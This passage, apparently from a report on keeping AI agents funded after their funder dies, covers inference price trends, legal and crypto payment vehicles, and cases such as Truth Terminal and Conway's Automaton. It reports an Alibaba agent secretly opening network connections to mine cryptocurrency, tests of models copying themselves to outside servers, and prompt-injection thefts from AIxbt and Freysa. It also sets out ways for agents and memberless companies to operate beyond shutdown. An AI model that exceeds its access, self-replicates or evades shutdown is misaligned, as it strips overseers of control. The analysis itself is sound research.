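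Zhu's main index also differs from the other studies in measuring the price of a token rather than the cost of a result. A newer model may need fewer tokens to reach the same score, which makes the result cheaper even at the same price per token. It may also need more, because many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimate is lower than some earlier ones. Epoch AI had previously tracked prices per token, and its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports a drop of tenfold or more between April 2023 and March 2025.

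The studies also cover different periods. Those that start earlier include the first years of commercial AI, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Zhu's study period ends just after GPT-5.6 Luna came out, and new models sometimes entered the data a month after launch. Including August 2026 would raise Zhu's rate from 0.51 to 0.73. Zhu left that month out because its prices came from a different source, and the median price change was zero among models with prices in both July and August.

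All of these results except the same-model price rely on benchmarks. A small, cheap model trained on questions from a test will look like a bargain on that test but may perform poorly on other work. Zhu found signs of such training in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked, and without those six the fastest estimate dropped from 0.89 to 0.38. Epoch AI's estimate could have a similar problem.

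### Discounts and subsidies

The studies use public prices, not what customers paid. Companies give discounts for repeated input, work that can wait, and large commitments. Zhu points out that if these discounts grew, the prices people paid fell faster than the index. An agent that sends the same long instructions with every call could get the discount for repeated input, but it is unlikely to get the terms a large company negotiates.

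The average price businesses pay can also fall while posted prices stay the same. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, uses figures from Silicon Data and the business-spending company Ramp to report that token prices plunged in 2026 while GPU rents rose. The article attributes the plunge to open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. This seems to conflict with Zhu's standstill. Part of the explanation may be that customers moved to cheaper models, as Ramp's lead economist describes. Phillips's article is also four months more recent than Zhu's data.

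Prices set during a price war are a poor basis for a long forecast. If companies are selling below cost to win customers, prices could rise again when investors want profits. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr suggested adding AI companies' losses to their prices and expected the adjusted prices to fall much more slowly, but nobody has published that calculation.

Phillips takes rising GPU rents and falling token prices as a sign that the industry's costs increasingly exceed what it can charge. The two trends alone don't show this, because better algorithms let a company produce more tokens from each hour of GPU time. The threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate would more than offset a 35% rise in rent. But that estimate doesn't show whether today's prices cover today's costs, and a funder can't tell how much of the recent fall in token prices would be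 reversed if they don't.

### The cost of a completed task

An agent's cost to finish a job is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the job takes. If the agent switches to a model that costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens, each job costs 50% more.

Zhu tried to measure this but could not establish whether the cost was rising or falling. One estimate was a fall of 0.48 a year, the other two were rises of 0.31 and 0.79, and all three intervals included zero. The main problem was that the token counts were all measured in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply them to earlier months too, so the estimates would not reflect any change in how many tokens a model used. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI had identified as the cheapest routes to some score, so this result doesn't contradict the 13-fold fall.

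The evidence on software work, which is closer to what agents do than a multiple-choice test, is also weak. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that prices fell 4.7-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, but the interval ran from a price rise to a 32-fold fall. They also found that the typical cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen, because people tested larger models that reasoned for longer. Likewise, if a funder let an agent always use the newest model, the agent would do better work but might never get cheaper to run.

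Benchmarks leave out other costs as well. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, who writes as Mira, argued that real work requires retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and that the full cost probably falls much more slowly than 13-fold a year. An unattended agent has no one to approve its work, so it must either pay for more automatic checks or accept more mistakes.

### Matching the price to the agent

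The funder's choice of model determines which of these rates belongs in the lifetime formula.

| Agent | Price that applies | Recent change | Reasonable log rate for planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs fixed open weights on a rented GPU | GPU rent | H100 rents up about 35% in ten months of 2026 | 0 to 0.2, with a rise in the early years as a test |
| Calls one commercial model | Same-model price | Almost flat | 0 to 0.07 |
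| Can switch between models | Fixed-capability price | From no fall to a very steep one | 0.5 to 1.5, with 0.1 as a test |

An agent with fixed open weights can keep the same model for as long as it can find a suitable machine. But it pays by the hour instead of by the token, and it gets almost nothing from the progress that has made AI cheaper for everyone else. Switching to a more efficient model would save money only if the agent could then rent a smaller GPU or use one for fewer hours.

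The funder could instead have the agent buy the same open model from hosting companies. In September 2026, Ornn found 18 to 22 hosts for several popular open models, and the most expensive charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest. An agent that can switch hosts is protected if one raises its price. But hosts compete to serve popular models, and far fewer may offer the agent's model once newer models have replaced it. The same-model price still applies, so the agent should not count on that price falling.

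If an agent is tied to one commercial model, its funder gets predictable answers at a price that is likely to stay about the same until the company withdraws the model. That may happen long before the money runs out, and the agent then has to switch models or stop.

An agent benefits from the price falls that Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues describe only if it can switch to cheaper models, and even then it may not get all of them. It needs an account or wallet that other providers accept, and instructions that work with models its funder never tried. Without a living funder, the agent would also have to decide for itself whether a cheaper model is good enough, perhaps by paying to test each new model on old questions with known answers. If it checks only once a year, it can keep paying the old price for months after a cheaper model comes out.

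The difference between these rates is large enough to decide whether the money can last. For the agent that spends a dollar an hour, prices would have to fall by 58% a year, a log rate of about 0.88. GPU rents and same-model prices have fallen much more slowly. Zhu's central estimate is also too low, and only the very top of its interval reaches 0.88. Epoch AI's rate for two-year-old abilities is well above 0.88, but to benefit from it the agent would have to keep finding the cheapest suitable model for as long as it runs. It would also still have to pay for a server.

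## Who can spend the money after the funder is gone

The agent with $10,000 can renew its server or move to a cheaper model only if the payments can still be authorized. A living funder usually authorizes them with a card or a password. After the funder is gone, a trustee, a company, a smart contract, a custodian that signs for the agent, or the agent's own software could do it. Whichever the funder chooses, other people keep some power to move or block the money.

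| Payer | Who authorizes payments | Who else can move or block the money |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee | A person or a trust company | Courts, the bank, and anyone with the right to enforce the trust |
| Company | Its directors or managers | Its owners, its creditors, the bank and the state that registered it |
| Smart contract | Fixed rules, once somebody triggers them | Anyone with an administrator's key, if there is one; the issuer of a stablecoin |
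| Custodian | A signing service, when the agent asks | The custodian, whoever controls the customer account, and the issuer of a stablecoin |
| Agent with the key in its own software | The agent | Anyone who copies the key, possibly including the host; the issuer of a stablecoin |
| Agent with the key in a secure enclave | The program inside the enclave | Whoever can change that program; the host, by switching off the machine; the issuer of a stablecoin |

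### Trustees and time limits

In a trust, a person or firm called the trustee owns money and must use it as the trust's terms require. A trustee can open a bank account, buy the government bonds that an agent can't own, and find a new model when the old one is no longer available. If the trustee dies or resigns, a court can appoint another.

An ordinary trust needs a beneficiary who can go to court if the trustee misuses the money, which an AI agent can't do. The funder could name their children instead, but the trustee would then have to act in the children's interests, which may not include running the agent. In England, adult beneficiaries who together own the whole trust can also agree to end it and divide the money.

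Alternatively, the funder could set up a trust for a purpose, such as keeping an online archive running. If the purpose is charitable, as public education is, the trust can last indefinitely and public officials can enforce it. English courts have traditionally refused to uphold trusts for private purposes because nobody could enforce them, with a few exceptions such as trusts to care for a pet or a grave.

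US law is more permissive. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, allows a trust for a private purpose but suggests a 21-year limit on enforcing it. It also lets a court remove any money that the purpose doesn't need. Delaware, the Cayman Islands and some other places allow private purpose trusts with no time limit. Hu and Long trace the traditional limits on trusts to a fear of the dead governing indefinitely.

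A 21-year limit on the trust could affect a cheap agent. At constant prices, $10,000 would run the hour-a-day agent for about 27 years, so more than $2,300 would be left when the trust ended. Fees are likely to be a bigger problem. A professional trustee who charged a minimum of $2,000 a year would use up the $10,000 in five years, even if the agent spent nothing. A friend or relative might serve as trustee for free, but may know little about AI models and could die soon after the funder.

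Trustees also use their own judgment. They can stop an agent that has become useless or harmful, but they can also ignore what the funder wanted, at least until someone objects. Hu and Long give the example of Franz Kafka, who trusted his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. Brod refused, which is why people can read *The Trial*.

### Companies with no owners

A company can hold a bank account, rent servers and sign up with model providers in its own name. When the funder dies, the heirs normally inherit the shares and can change what the company does, or close it and keep the money. Someone also has to file the company's reports and pay its fees. If nobody does, the registry eventually dissolves the company, and in England whatever it still owns generally goes to the Crown.

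The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that US law already makes it possible to have a company with no owners, run by software. His method has three steps:

1. A person forms a limited liability company, or LLC, and becomes its only member, as the owners of an LLC are called.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, which commits the company to act as a particular program directs.
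3. The person withdraws, which leaves a company with no members and nobody entitled to rewrite the agreement.

Although the program would still not be a legal person, the company is one, so the company could own property and make contracts whenever the program's output called for this.

Bayern's argument depends on how far an operating agreement can override state law. Many states have based their LLC laws on a model law that dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this rule as a default that the agreement can replace. He also described a fallback in which two LLCs own each other, so that each has a member even though no human owns either.

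The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts would be unlikely to accept this reading, which would give software powers that no legislature had meant to grant. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed with Bayern about the law but considered the result dangerous, since such a company could commit crimes with no person for the state to punish. LoPucki also doubted that governments would close the gap, because they compete for company registration fees. Xu, who wants agents to become economic equals of humans, writes that agents still depend on human directors or beneficiaries even when they operate through shell companies or trusts.

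A memberless company would have trouble long before a court considered its status. Banks usually want to know which living person controls a business before they open an account. US states also require an LLC to have someone at a local address who can receive legal papers, and the company would have to keep paying for that service. An heir or creditor could challenge the arrangement years later, when the funder could no longer defend or replace it.

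### Smart contracts and proof of death

A smart contract needs no bank or living owner, and it can limit how fast the money is spent. If it releases only $100 a month, an agent's mistake can't cost more than a month's allowance. But its rules may become outdated. If the server company closes, a contract that can pay only that company will lock up the rest of the money or send it to an address that nobody uses.

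Many contracts give an administrator the power to change their rules so that mistakes can be fixed. After the funder's death, whoever has the administrator's key holds that power and could use it to take the money. A funder who wants to avoid that risk has to accept rules that nobody can fix.

The contract also can't force a company to accept coins. If a server company wants dollars, the coins have to pass through an exchange or a payment firm. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) identifies exchanges, custodial wallets and stablecoin issuers as the places where governments can most easily exert control. In general, nobody can halt a bitcoin payment between two people who hold their own keys.

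Some funders will want the contract to release money only after they die, but a blockchain cannot observe a death. Hu and Long propose a procedure in which anyone who reports the death must put down a deposit. Statements from official registries and chosen witnesses strengthen the claim, as does a long silence from the funder. A waiting period follows, shorter if the evidence is strong, and any authenticated message from the funder cancels the process.

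Hu and Fangting imagine a similar system that also decides who gets the agent. The agent goes first to a named heir. If the heir doesn't claim it, registered humans vote on a new steward, and if too few vote, it becomes common property. Hu and Fangting then look for ways to cheat the system. Thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living person dead, and an agent could use purchased identity documents to invent a human owner and so inherit itself. Every fix they consider requires more notaries, registrars or courts, which are institutions that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

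Both proposals are works of speculative design. A simpler option is a contract that releases the money if the funder sends no message for, say, a year. This needs no witnesses, but it would also release the money if the funder were alive and had only lost the key.

### Custodians

A custodian keeps the private key and signs payments when the agent requests them. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of how agents make transactions, describes one such service, Turnkey, which keeps keys in a secure enclave so that the agent's software never handles them. Before signing, Turnkey checks the payment against rules set by the customer, such as a list of approved recipients, a maximum amount and a limit on how often the agent can pay.

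These limits can prevent expensive mistakes. Marino and Juels report that an agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 in a coin called SOL but sent coins worth $450,000. Blockchain payments generally can't be reversed, but a limit of $1,000 per payment would have blocked this one.

The same rules can cause problems for an agent once its funder is gone. Most of the savings from cheaper inference go to agents that can change models, which often means paying a new company. If that company isn't on the approved list and nobody can edit the list, the agent must stay with its old supplier. A dollar limit could also become too low if prices rise. The funder could allow many suppliers and set a generous limit from the start, but this would weaken the protection against mistakes.

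The custodian is also a company with terms of service, and it probably charges a monthly fee. If nobody pays the fee or the company closes, the agent may be unable to get the signatures it needs to spend the money still in its wallet.

### Keys that the agent holds itself

The simplest arrangement is to put the private key in the agent's own software. The agent can then pay anyone who accepts its coins, without anyone's approval. Anyone else who gets a copy of the key can spend the coins too, which might include an heir who finds the funder's backup or an employee of the hosting company. Hu and Fangting point out that ownership of such an agent lasts exactly as long as the person with the key lives, since the blockchain's records don't show whether an inactive owner has died.

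The key can be lost with the rented server if the only copy is stored there. Suppose a software error causes the agent to miss a server payment. The host suspends the server and later deletes it, and the $10,000 stays visible on the blockchain but nobody can spend it. A backup would prevent this, but it would give one more person or place access to the money.

A secure enclave offers some protection from the host. The agent creates its key inside the enclave and seals it there. According to Hu and Fangting, even the person who deployed the agent can't then extract the key or sign in the agent's place. The host can still switch off the machine. In some designs, sealing also ties the key to one processor, so the funder needs to know in advance how the key would reach a new machine when that processor fails.

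An enclave also protects whatever program is inside it, including a faulty one. It can prove which code is running, but Allen and colleagues note that this doesn't tell an outsider whether the code is trustworthy. If the funder has kept the right to update the program, anyone who inherits that right may be able to redirect the money, but if nobody has that right, nobody can repair the program.

For a small archive agent, a relative with a list of instructions and some of the money in a bank account may be more reliable than any of these technical arrangements. Unlike an enclave, a relative can call the server company. The technical arrangements are more useful to a funder who has nobody to trust, or who wants the agent to continue even if the heirs would rather have the money.

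### How machines pay each other

Payment cards suit people who make a few purchases of several dollars each. Xu gives a typical processing fee of 30 cents plus a percentage, and the 30 cents alone is 300 times the price of a model call that costs a tenth of a cent. Model companies avoid charging a card for every call by selling credit in advance, but the credit can expire, and buying more requires an account and usually a card.

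x402 is an open standard for paying by the request. A program asks a website for something, such as a news article or a model's answer, and the website replies with a price. The program signs a payment and asks again, and the website delivers once it has checked the payment. The name comes from 402, the code that web servers use for "payment required". Allen and colleagues report that payments through x402 and similar standards are overwhelmingly in stablecoins.

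An agent that can buy inference this way doesn't have to hold credit that expires. The agent that would have lost $1,240 of its prepaid balance after a year could keep that money in its wallet and spend it later. But it would pay a small transaction fee for each call. If a call cost one cent, a fee of a tenth of a cent would add 10% to its bill.

The agent can use x402 only with companies that accept it. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare supports it, and Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter among the services that take cryptocurrency for inference. Marino and Juels say Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have also developed ways for agents to pay through ordinary accounts. Those products generally let an agent shop for a customer, so the agent loses access when the customer's account closes. Allen and colleagues think the cryptocurrency industry has shown that agents can pay with coins but still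 needs to show, with numbers, that this works better than the alternatives.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X, is probably the best-known AI system with money. It launched in June 2024, according to Schmidt's *When AI Agents Become Crypto Millionaires*. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer from New Zealand. He built it by further training Llama 70b, a model whose weights anyone can download, according to CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

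The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen talked with the bot on X that summer and offered it money. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, its replies included requests for a processor of its own, $10,000–15,000 for more training and $20,000–30,000 as a reserve in case it became less able to earn. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin, which Helm describes as an apparent attempt to help fund Ayrey's project. If bitcoin's price stayed the same, that would pay for nearly six years of running an agent at a dollar an hour.

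Much more came from a coin called GOAT, which an anonymous developer created in response to the bot's posts. The developer sent some to the bot's wallet, and traders bid up the price as the bot promoted it. Estimates of the wallet's value vary widely. Ettinger examined the claims in October 2024 and found nearly $500,000 from traders' donations, while Schmidt gives $1.5 million and All Global News' *Truth Terminal* gives about $37.5 million. GOAT's price swung a great deal, and selling such a large holding would have pushed it down.

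The published accounts of the bot's wallet show that people controlled the money, although Schmidt uses the bot as an example of a new kind of independent economic actor. IQ.wiki's *truth terminal* quotes Ayrey as saying that he managed the wallet himself and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. It adds that the bot could only produce text and couldn't trade or create coins. All Global News reports that withdrawals needed the approval of both Ayrey and a council. The two accounts may refer to different wallets or different times.

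Ayrey also influenced what the bot wrote. He told CIP that he chose among branches of its output and steered it toward novel ones. If he had died in 2024, the bot would have had plenty of money but no way to pay for its next post. It was evidently still active about 16 months after its launch, when the BBC reported on an effort to have it recognized as a person.

### Spore.fun

The agents of Spore.fun had much more control over their money. Marvin Tong of Phala Network, which provides computing in secure enclaves, created the project in 2024 as a survival contest among AI agents. Hu and Fangting write that the agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts and launch coins to pay their running costs. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) emphasizes that the agents compete for real buyers and online attention, whereas most AI experiments use fixed tests.

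An agent could produce two "children" once its coin reached a "fully diluted valuation" of 500,000, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). This valuation is the coin's latest price multiplied by the number of coins that can ever exist, and it can be far higher than the money available to the agent. If an agent issued a billion coins and they last sold for $0.0005 each, the valuation would be $500,000 even if the agent had received only a few dollars.

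People who bought the coins paid for the agents to run. They also voted on what the agents' offspring would be like, so humans still partly directed the agents even though nobody could take their keys. Hu and Fangting report that some agents survived in the market and others died out, but they don't give a typical lifespan.

Coin sales are an unreliable source of income for a long-lived agent. Buyers mostly hope to resell the coins at a higher price, and the income can stop as soon as they lose interest. Qu and colleagues observe that most agents of this type rely on a single source of income, usually such coins, so a change in one platform's policies could also end that income.

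### Conway's Automaton

The Automaton, which Conway Research released in early 2026, is meant to earn money by selling useful work. The project's documentation, *Automaton*, describes a program that creates its own wallet when it first starts. When its balance is low, it moves to a cheaper AI model, checks for tasks less often and drops inessential work. When the balance is nearly gone, it does as little inference as possible while it looks for income. An Automaton that does well can pay to start another, which gets its own wallet and starting funds.

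The Automaton's independence is limited because it runs on Conway Cloud, a service from the same company. Conway Cloud sells servers, domain names and access to models for stablecoins, and doesn't require a human customer. An Automaton's survival depends on its credit with this service. OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that Conway's closed-source server does the accounting and checks the transactions. If Conway shut down, a running Automaton could lose its credit, server and access to models together, although it might still have coins in its wallet. Anyone can copy and change the Automaton's code, so a person could adapt it to other suppliers.

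The person who starts an Automaton has the right to inspect everything it does and provides its first money. After that, the Automaton depends on its customers for income. Neither Conway Research nor *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, a Bankless article on the project, says how long any Automaton has run or how much it has earned. Bankless considered it unproven that Conway Cloud could work at any meaningful scale.

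Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, objected to the project, arguing that it was a mistake to build agents that "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI". This objection applies more strongly to an agent whose funder has died, because there may be nobody checking its work. The developer Nader Dabit defended the project as the kind of odd experiment that has moved cryptocurrency forward.

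### An OpenClaw agent that paid for another

OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent program that checks for things to do at set intervals. Each check costs money, which the user normally pays, and Bankless notes that leaving an agent running overnight can produce a surprisingly large bill.

One OpenClaw agent reportedly paid for a second one, but the money could have come from the first agent's owner. The purchase is weak evidence that the first agent was independent, since an owner who can shut it down may be able to shut down the second too. It also doesn't show that either agent could earn enough to pay its next bill.

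Allen and colleagues cite tests in which AI models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In other tests they cite, models could do many of the tasks needed to copy themselves to outside servers, but failed to complete the whole process. The models had particular trouble with identity checks, and having money did not solve this because the companies also wanted to know who the customer was.

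| Case | Who controlled the money | Who paid | Known running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey, possibly with a council | Andreessen and coin traders | At least 16 months |
| Spore.fun | The agents, through keys in enclaves | Buyers of the agents' coins | From 2024; some agents died out |
| Automaton | The agent for its wallet; Conway for its credit | The person who started it, then any customers | Not reported |
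| OpenClaw agent | Unclear | Unclear, possibly its owner | Not reported |

### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues rank agents by how much they still depend on other people.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks on accounts that a sponsor provides | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
| 2. Self-funding | Holds and spends money, and earns enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down its machine or account |
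| 3. Replicating | Starts copies of itself with other hosts | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Adaptive | Also changes its own methods and code as conditions change | No single party |

On this scale, Truth Terminal was at Level 1, despite its wealth. An Automaton that earned enough to cover its own running costs would be at Level 2, but one company could still stop all its copies if they all ran on Conway Cloud. Qu and colleagues don't think any existing agent has reached Level 4.

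An agent reaches Level 2 when it meets the break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is its expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right are for inference, outside tools, cloud services, transaction fees, and failures and retries.

An agent with an endowment is hard to classify under this scheme. Suppose a trustee invests the $10,000 at 4% and uses the $400 annual income to run an agent for an hour a day, which costs $365 a year. If investment income counts as revenue, the agent breaks even without any customers. But the trustee is a sponsor and can stop paying, so the agent is still at Level 1 in terms of control.

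The condition also uses an average, which isn't enough to keep an agent going. If income varies from week to week and only matches costs on average, a run of bad weeks will eventually empty any reserve. An agent needs an average surplus to have a chance of lasting forever. With an average weekly surplus of m, a standard deviation of s and a reserve of B, the chance that it ever runs out is roughly:

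e^(−2mB/s²)

Suppose an agent costs $168 a week to run and earns $200 a week on average, with a standard deviation of $200. If it starts with a reserve of $250, it has about a 67% chance of eventually running out of money. A reserve of $1,000 lowers that chance to about 20%. These figures assume that each week's income is independent and that average income never falls, which is optimistic for a business that nobody supervises. A funder who expects an agent to support itself should still leave it a reserve.

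### Whether a wallet makes an agent independent

Developers of wallets for agents often claim that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and survive on its own. Allen and colleagues list this as a common misconception. They say an agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it can act on what it perceives and learns without following a fixed script, and "execution autonomy" if people can't easily tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither, because it doesn't make the agent more capable, and whoever runs the server or the model can still turn the agent off.

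In their view, a wallet provides automation by letting the agent make a payment without waiting for a person to approve it. Ordinary financial companies can also arrange this. Blockchains do have one advantage: they process payments from programs and people in the same way, and those payments are difficult to block.

Qu and colleagues consider the wallet more important. They call it necessary for an agent to operate across companies and countries, because nobody can disable it at the blockchain level. They also argue that companies and governments can make self-supporting agents rarer but can't prevent them entirely, because an agent can spread over several hosts. However, their own second level has the weakness that Allen and colleagues describe. The two groups mainly disagree about how soon agents will overcome the remaining obstacles, which can't be determined from whether an agent has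 a wallet.

There is little research on AI agents that fund their own operations. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which maps work on AI agents and blockchains, places them in one of the emptiest parts of its map. It finds that most projects help people make decisions or act within set limits.

The agent with $10,000 only needs to pay a few bills on time, and a wallet can help with that. It doesn't need to earn money or resist being shut down. But having a wallet doesn't ensure that a host will keep the server running or that a company will keep offering an old model.

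### Whether agents earn more than they cost

Much of the published evidence on agents' earnings is old for a fast-moving field. The 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects dates from October 2025. Allen and colleagues cite a finding by METR, a group that tests AI agents, that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster recently. At that rate, the length more than triples in a year, so the 2.5% figure is weak evidence of what agents can do today.

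Tests in which an agent runs a business measure profit more directly. In spring 2025, Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold some goods for less than they cost. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped making a loss.

Results in simulations have improved similarly. In Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. In November 2025, the best model finished with about $5,500, and in February 2026 another finished with about $8,000. Models have continued to improve since, so these results are probably not the limit.

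The shop and the simulation both gave the agent a business with a location and willing buyers. An agent without a funder would have to find and keep its own customers. To judge whether it could support itself, one would also have to subtract the cost of the model from the profits. Qu and colleagues add that agents' small early mistakes can still grow over a long job, and that an agent's attempts to improve itself can break things that used to work.

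An agent's profits can also depend on somebody else paying its costs. Marino and Juels describe an agent at Alibaba that, without any instruction, opened hidden network connections and began mining cryptocurrency. Mining produces coins but uses a lot of computing, and Alibaba was providing the machines. An agent that had to rent them might well have made a loss.

Qu and colleagues reply that an agent doesn't have to be profitable at everything, or all the time. It could specialize in one kind of work and shut down when there is none. This seems reasonable, and falling inference prices will make more kinds of work profitable. The archive agent might charge a few cents for difficult questions and need only a handful of customers a day to cover an hour of inference.

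But better and cheaper models will also help the agent's competitors. If many agents can do the same job, the price of that job should fall toward the cost of the inference it takes. Suppose an agent earns $200 a week and spends $166 on inference and $2 on a server, leaving a surplus of $32. If competition makes the agent's income fall as fast as the price of inference, and the agent doesn't sell more work, the surplus shrinks to about 12 cents after prices have halved four times. After a fifth halving, the agent loses nearly a dollar a week, because the server still costs $2. To stay in business, it would have to sell much more of the same work or find something new to sell.

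## What stops a program that still has money

An agent can stop with most of its $10,000 unspent. The company that provides its model may withdraw it, its host may close, its coins may lose their value, its key may be lost, or a thief may trick it into handing over the money. Somebody may also shut it down on purpose. There is enough evidence to estimate a yearly rate for a few of these risks, and a funder can combine those rates with the lifetime formula.

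### Model withdrawals

Once a company shuts down a model, every request to it fails, however much credit the customer has. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, rechecked a list of 22 retirements at three companies. The models had lasted 18.7 months on average, with a range of 3.9 to 40.3 months. That average corresponds to about 0.64 retirements per model per year, but the true rate is probably somewhat lower because the list leaves out models that are still on sale. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) gives dates for two well-known models that imply similar lifespans of about 16 months each: Claude Sonnet 3.5 lasted from June 2024 to October 2025, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-5, released in August 2025, for retirement in December 2026.

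AI companies announce in advance when they will retire models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, while OpenAI promises six months for its main models but as little as two weeks for previews. Many developers still miss the deadline. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved programs off retired models, and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. The median change was 39 days late. Some of those programs were probably not in use, since human checkers classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs to a live service. Longer notice seemed to help. When OpenAI gave a year's warning for one service, only about 13% of the changes were late.

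Somebody eventually fixed all of these programs. In 94% of cases the developer had to edit the program's source code, usually because the model's name was written into it. An unattended agent has no developer to do this, so it can keep running after its model is retired only if its funder gave it a way to choose another model and permission to switch to it.

The failure can also go unnoticed. Kim describes a program for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" to everything once its model was gone, because its error-handling code supplied that as a default answer. The archive agent could similarly keep paying for its server while showing every visitor the same default apology message.

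Switching models keeps an agent running but may change what it does. Ku and Siddiqui compared an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, with one that the hosting company Groq recommends as its replacement. The two models disagreed on 19 of 50 cases that each called for approval or refusal. They ran with different settings, which may explain some of the disagreements.

The same model can last longer with one seller than another. Anthropic stopped serving Claude Sonnet 3.7 directly in February 2026, but Google Cloud set a later date for its customers. An agent with accounts at both would have gained some time to find a replacement. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, but customers can't send requests to the archived models.

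### Hosts and networks that close

In September 2013 the cloud storage company Nirvanix told its customers that it was closing and gave them about two weeks to remove their data. Customers who had paid years ahead got no extra time, and a dead customer's files would have been lost if nobody else moved them.

The best available closure rate for hosts comes from Akash, where the number of active providers fell by about 8% in one quarter. If that decline continued, each provider's closure rate would be about 0.33 per year. Large cloud companies close far less often, but they do discontinue individual services and server types.

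Blockchains are too few and too young to give a useful failure rate. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while some other blockchains have had several. They also call many cryptocurrency projects "decentralized in name only", so one company's failure could end a network that appears to have no owner.

### Coins that lose their value

TerraUSD was a stablecoin with no dollars behind it. Its designers relied on trading with a sister coin to hold the price at a dollar. In May 2022 holders rushed to sell, and within about a week it was worth less than 20 cents. An agent with $10,000 in TerraUSD would have lost more than four-fifths of its running time, even though it still had all its coins. Arweave's endowment and Akash's credits also depend on the value of their networks' own coins.

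A stablecoin with real reserves can still become unusable on a particular network. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, describe how Circle withdrew its stablecoin, USDC, from the TRON blockchain. Circle stopped creating coins there in February 2024 and gave holders a year to transfer theirs elsewhere. That was plenty of time for a person who read the announcement, but a program that only checked its balance would not have detected the problem before the deadline.

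Failure rates vary so much between coins that an average would be misleading. Most coins are speculative ventures that people abandon within months, but the two largest stablecoins have each stayed close to a dollar for years, apart from brief drops.

### Lost keys and stolen money

In 2013 James Howells, a Welsh computer engineer, threw out a hard drive with the key to about 8,000 bitcoin, which are still visible on the blockchain. He spent more than a decade trying to get permission to search the landfill, and an English judge dismissed his case in January 2025.

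Nobody has a reliable yearly rate for lost keys, because there is no way to tell from an unmoved coin whether its key is lost or its owner is just holding it. Babbush and colleagues count about 2.3 million bitcoin that have exposed public keys and have not moved for at least five years. People assume that many of the keys to these coins no longer exist. But some old keys survive. EconoTimes' *At Least 2,350 Bitcoin Shift From Pre-2011 Holdings Amid Quantum Debate* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 holders moved at least 2,350 bitcoin held since before 2011.

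Agents are also vulnerable because they read messages from strangers. Marino and Juels report that an attacker slipped commands to AIxbt, a popular agent with its own money, and got it to send $100,000 worth of ether, the coin of the Ethereum blockchain.

A public game called Freysa gives a rough idea of how often such attempts succeed. In November 2024, players paid to send messages to an AI agent instructed never to release its prize money. The 482nd message persuaded it to hand over about $47,000. If an agent that answers the public faced one serious attempt a week, and each had a 1-in-482 chance of success, it would lose its money about once every nine years. This is only an illustration, because Freysa's players could learn from each other's failures, and both models and attackers have improved since. A payment limit outside the model's control, such as one set by a custodian, would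 reduce the loss from each successful attempt.

### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

All the wallets described so far depend on a signature scheme, the method a network uses to check that a payment came from someone with the private key. Software can quickly compute the matching public key from a private key, but the reverse calculation is supposed to be impractical. Anyone who found a practical way to do it could take the coins from any wallet whose public key they had seen.

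On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which consist of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

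They named no algorithms, and neither did the US government, so the public can't tell whether the findings concern the signatures of any cryptocurrency. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that the National Security Agency had already urged operators of sensitive government systems on December 2 to speed up their own switch. The exchange Coinbase had said that recent Anthropic research did not affect Bitcoin's or Ethereum's signatures. But it was discussing an earlier announcement, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, a type of post-quantum method.

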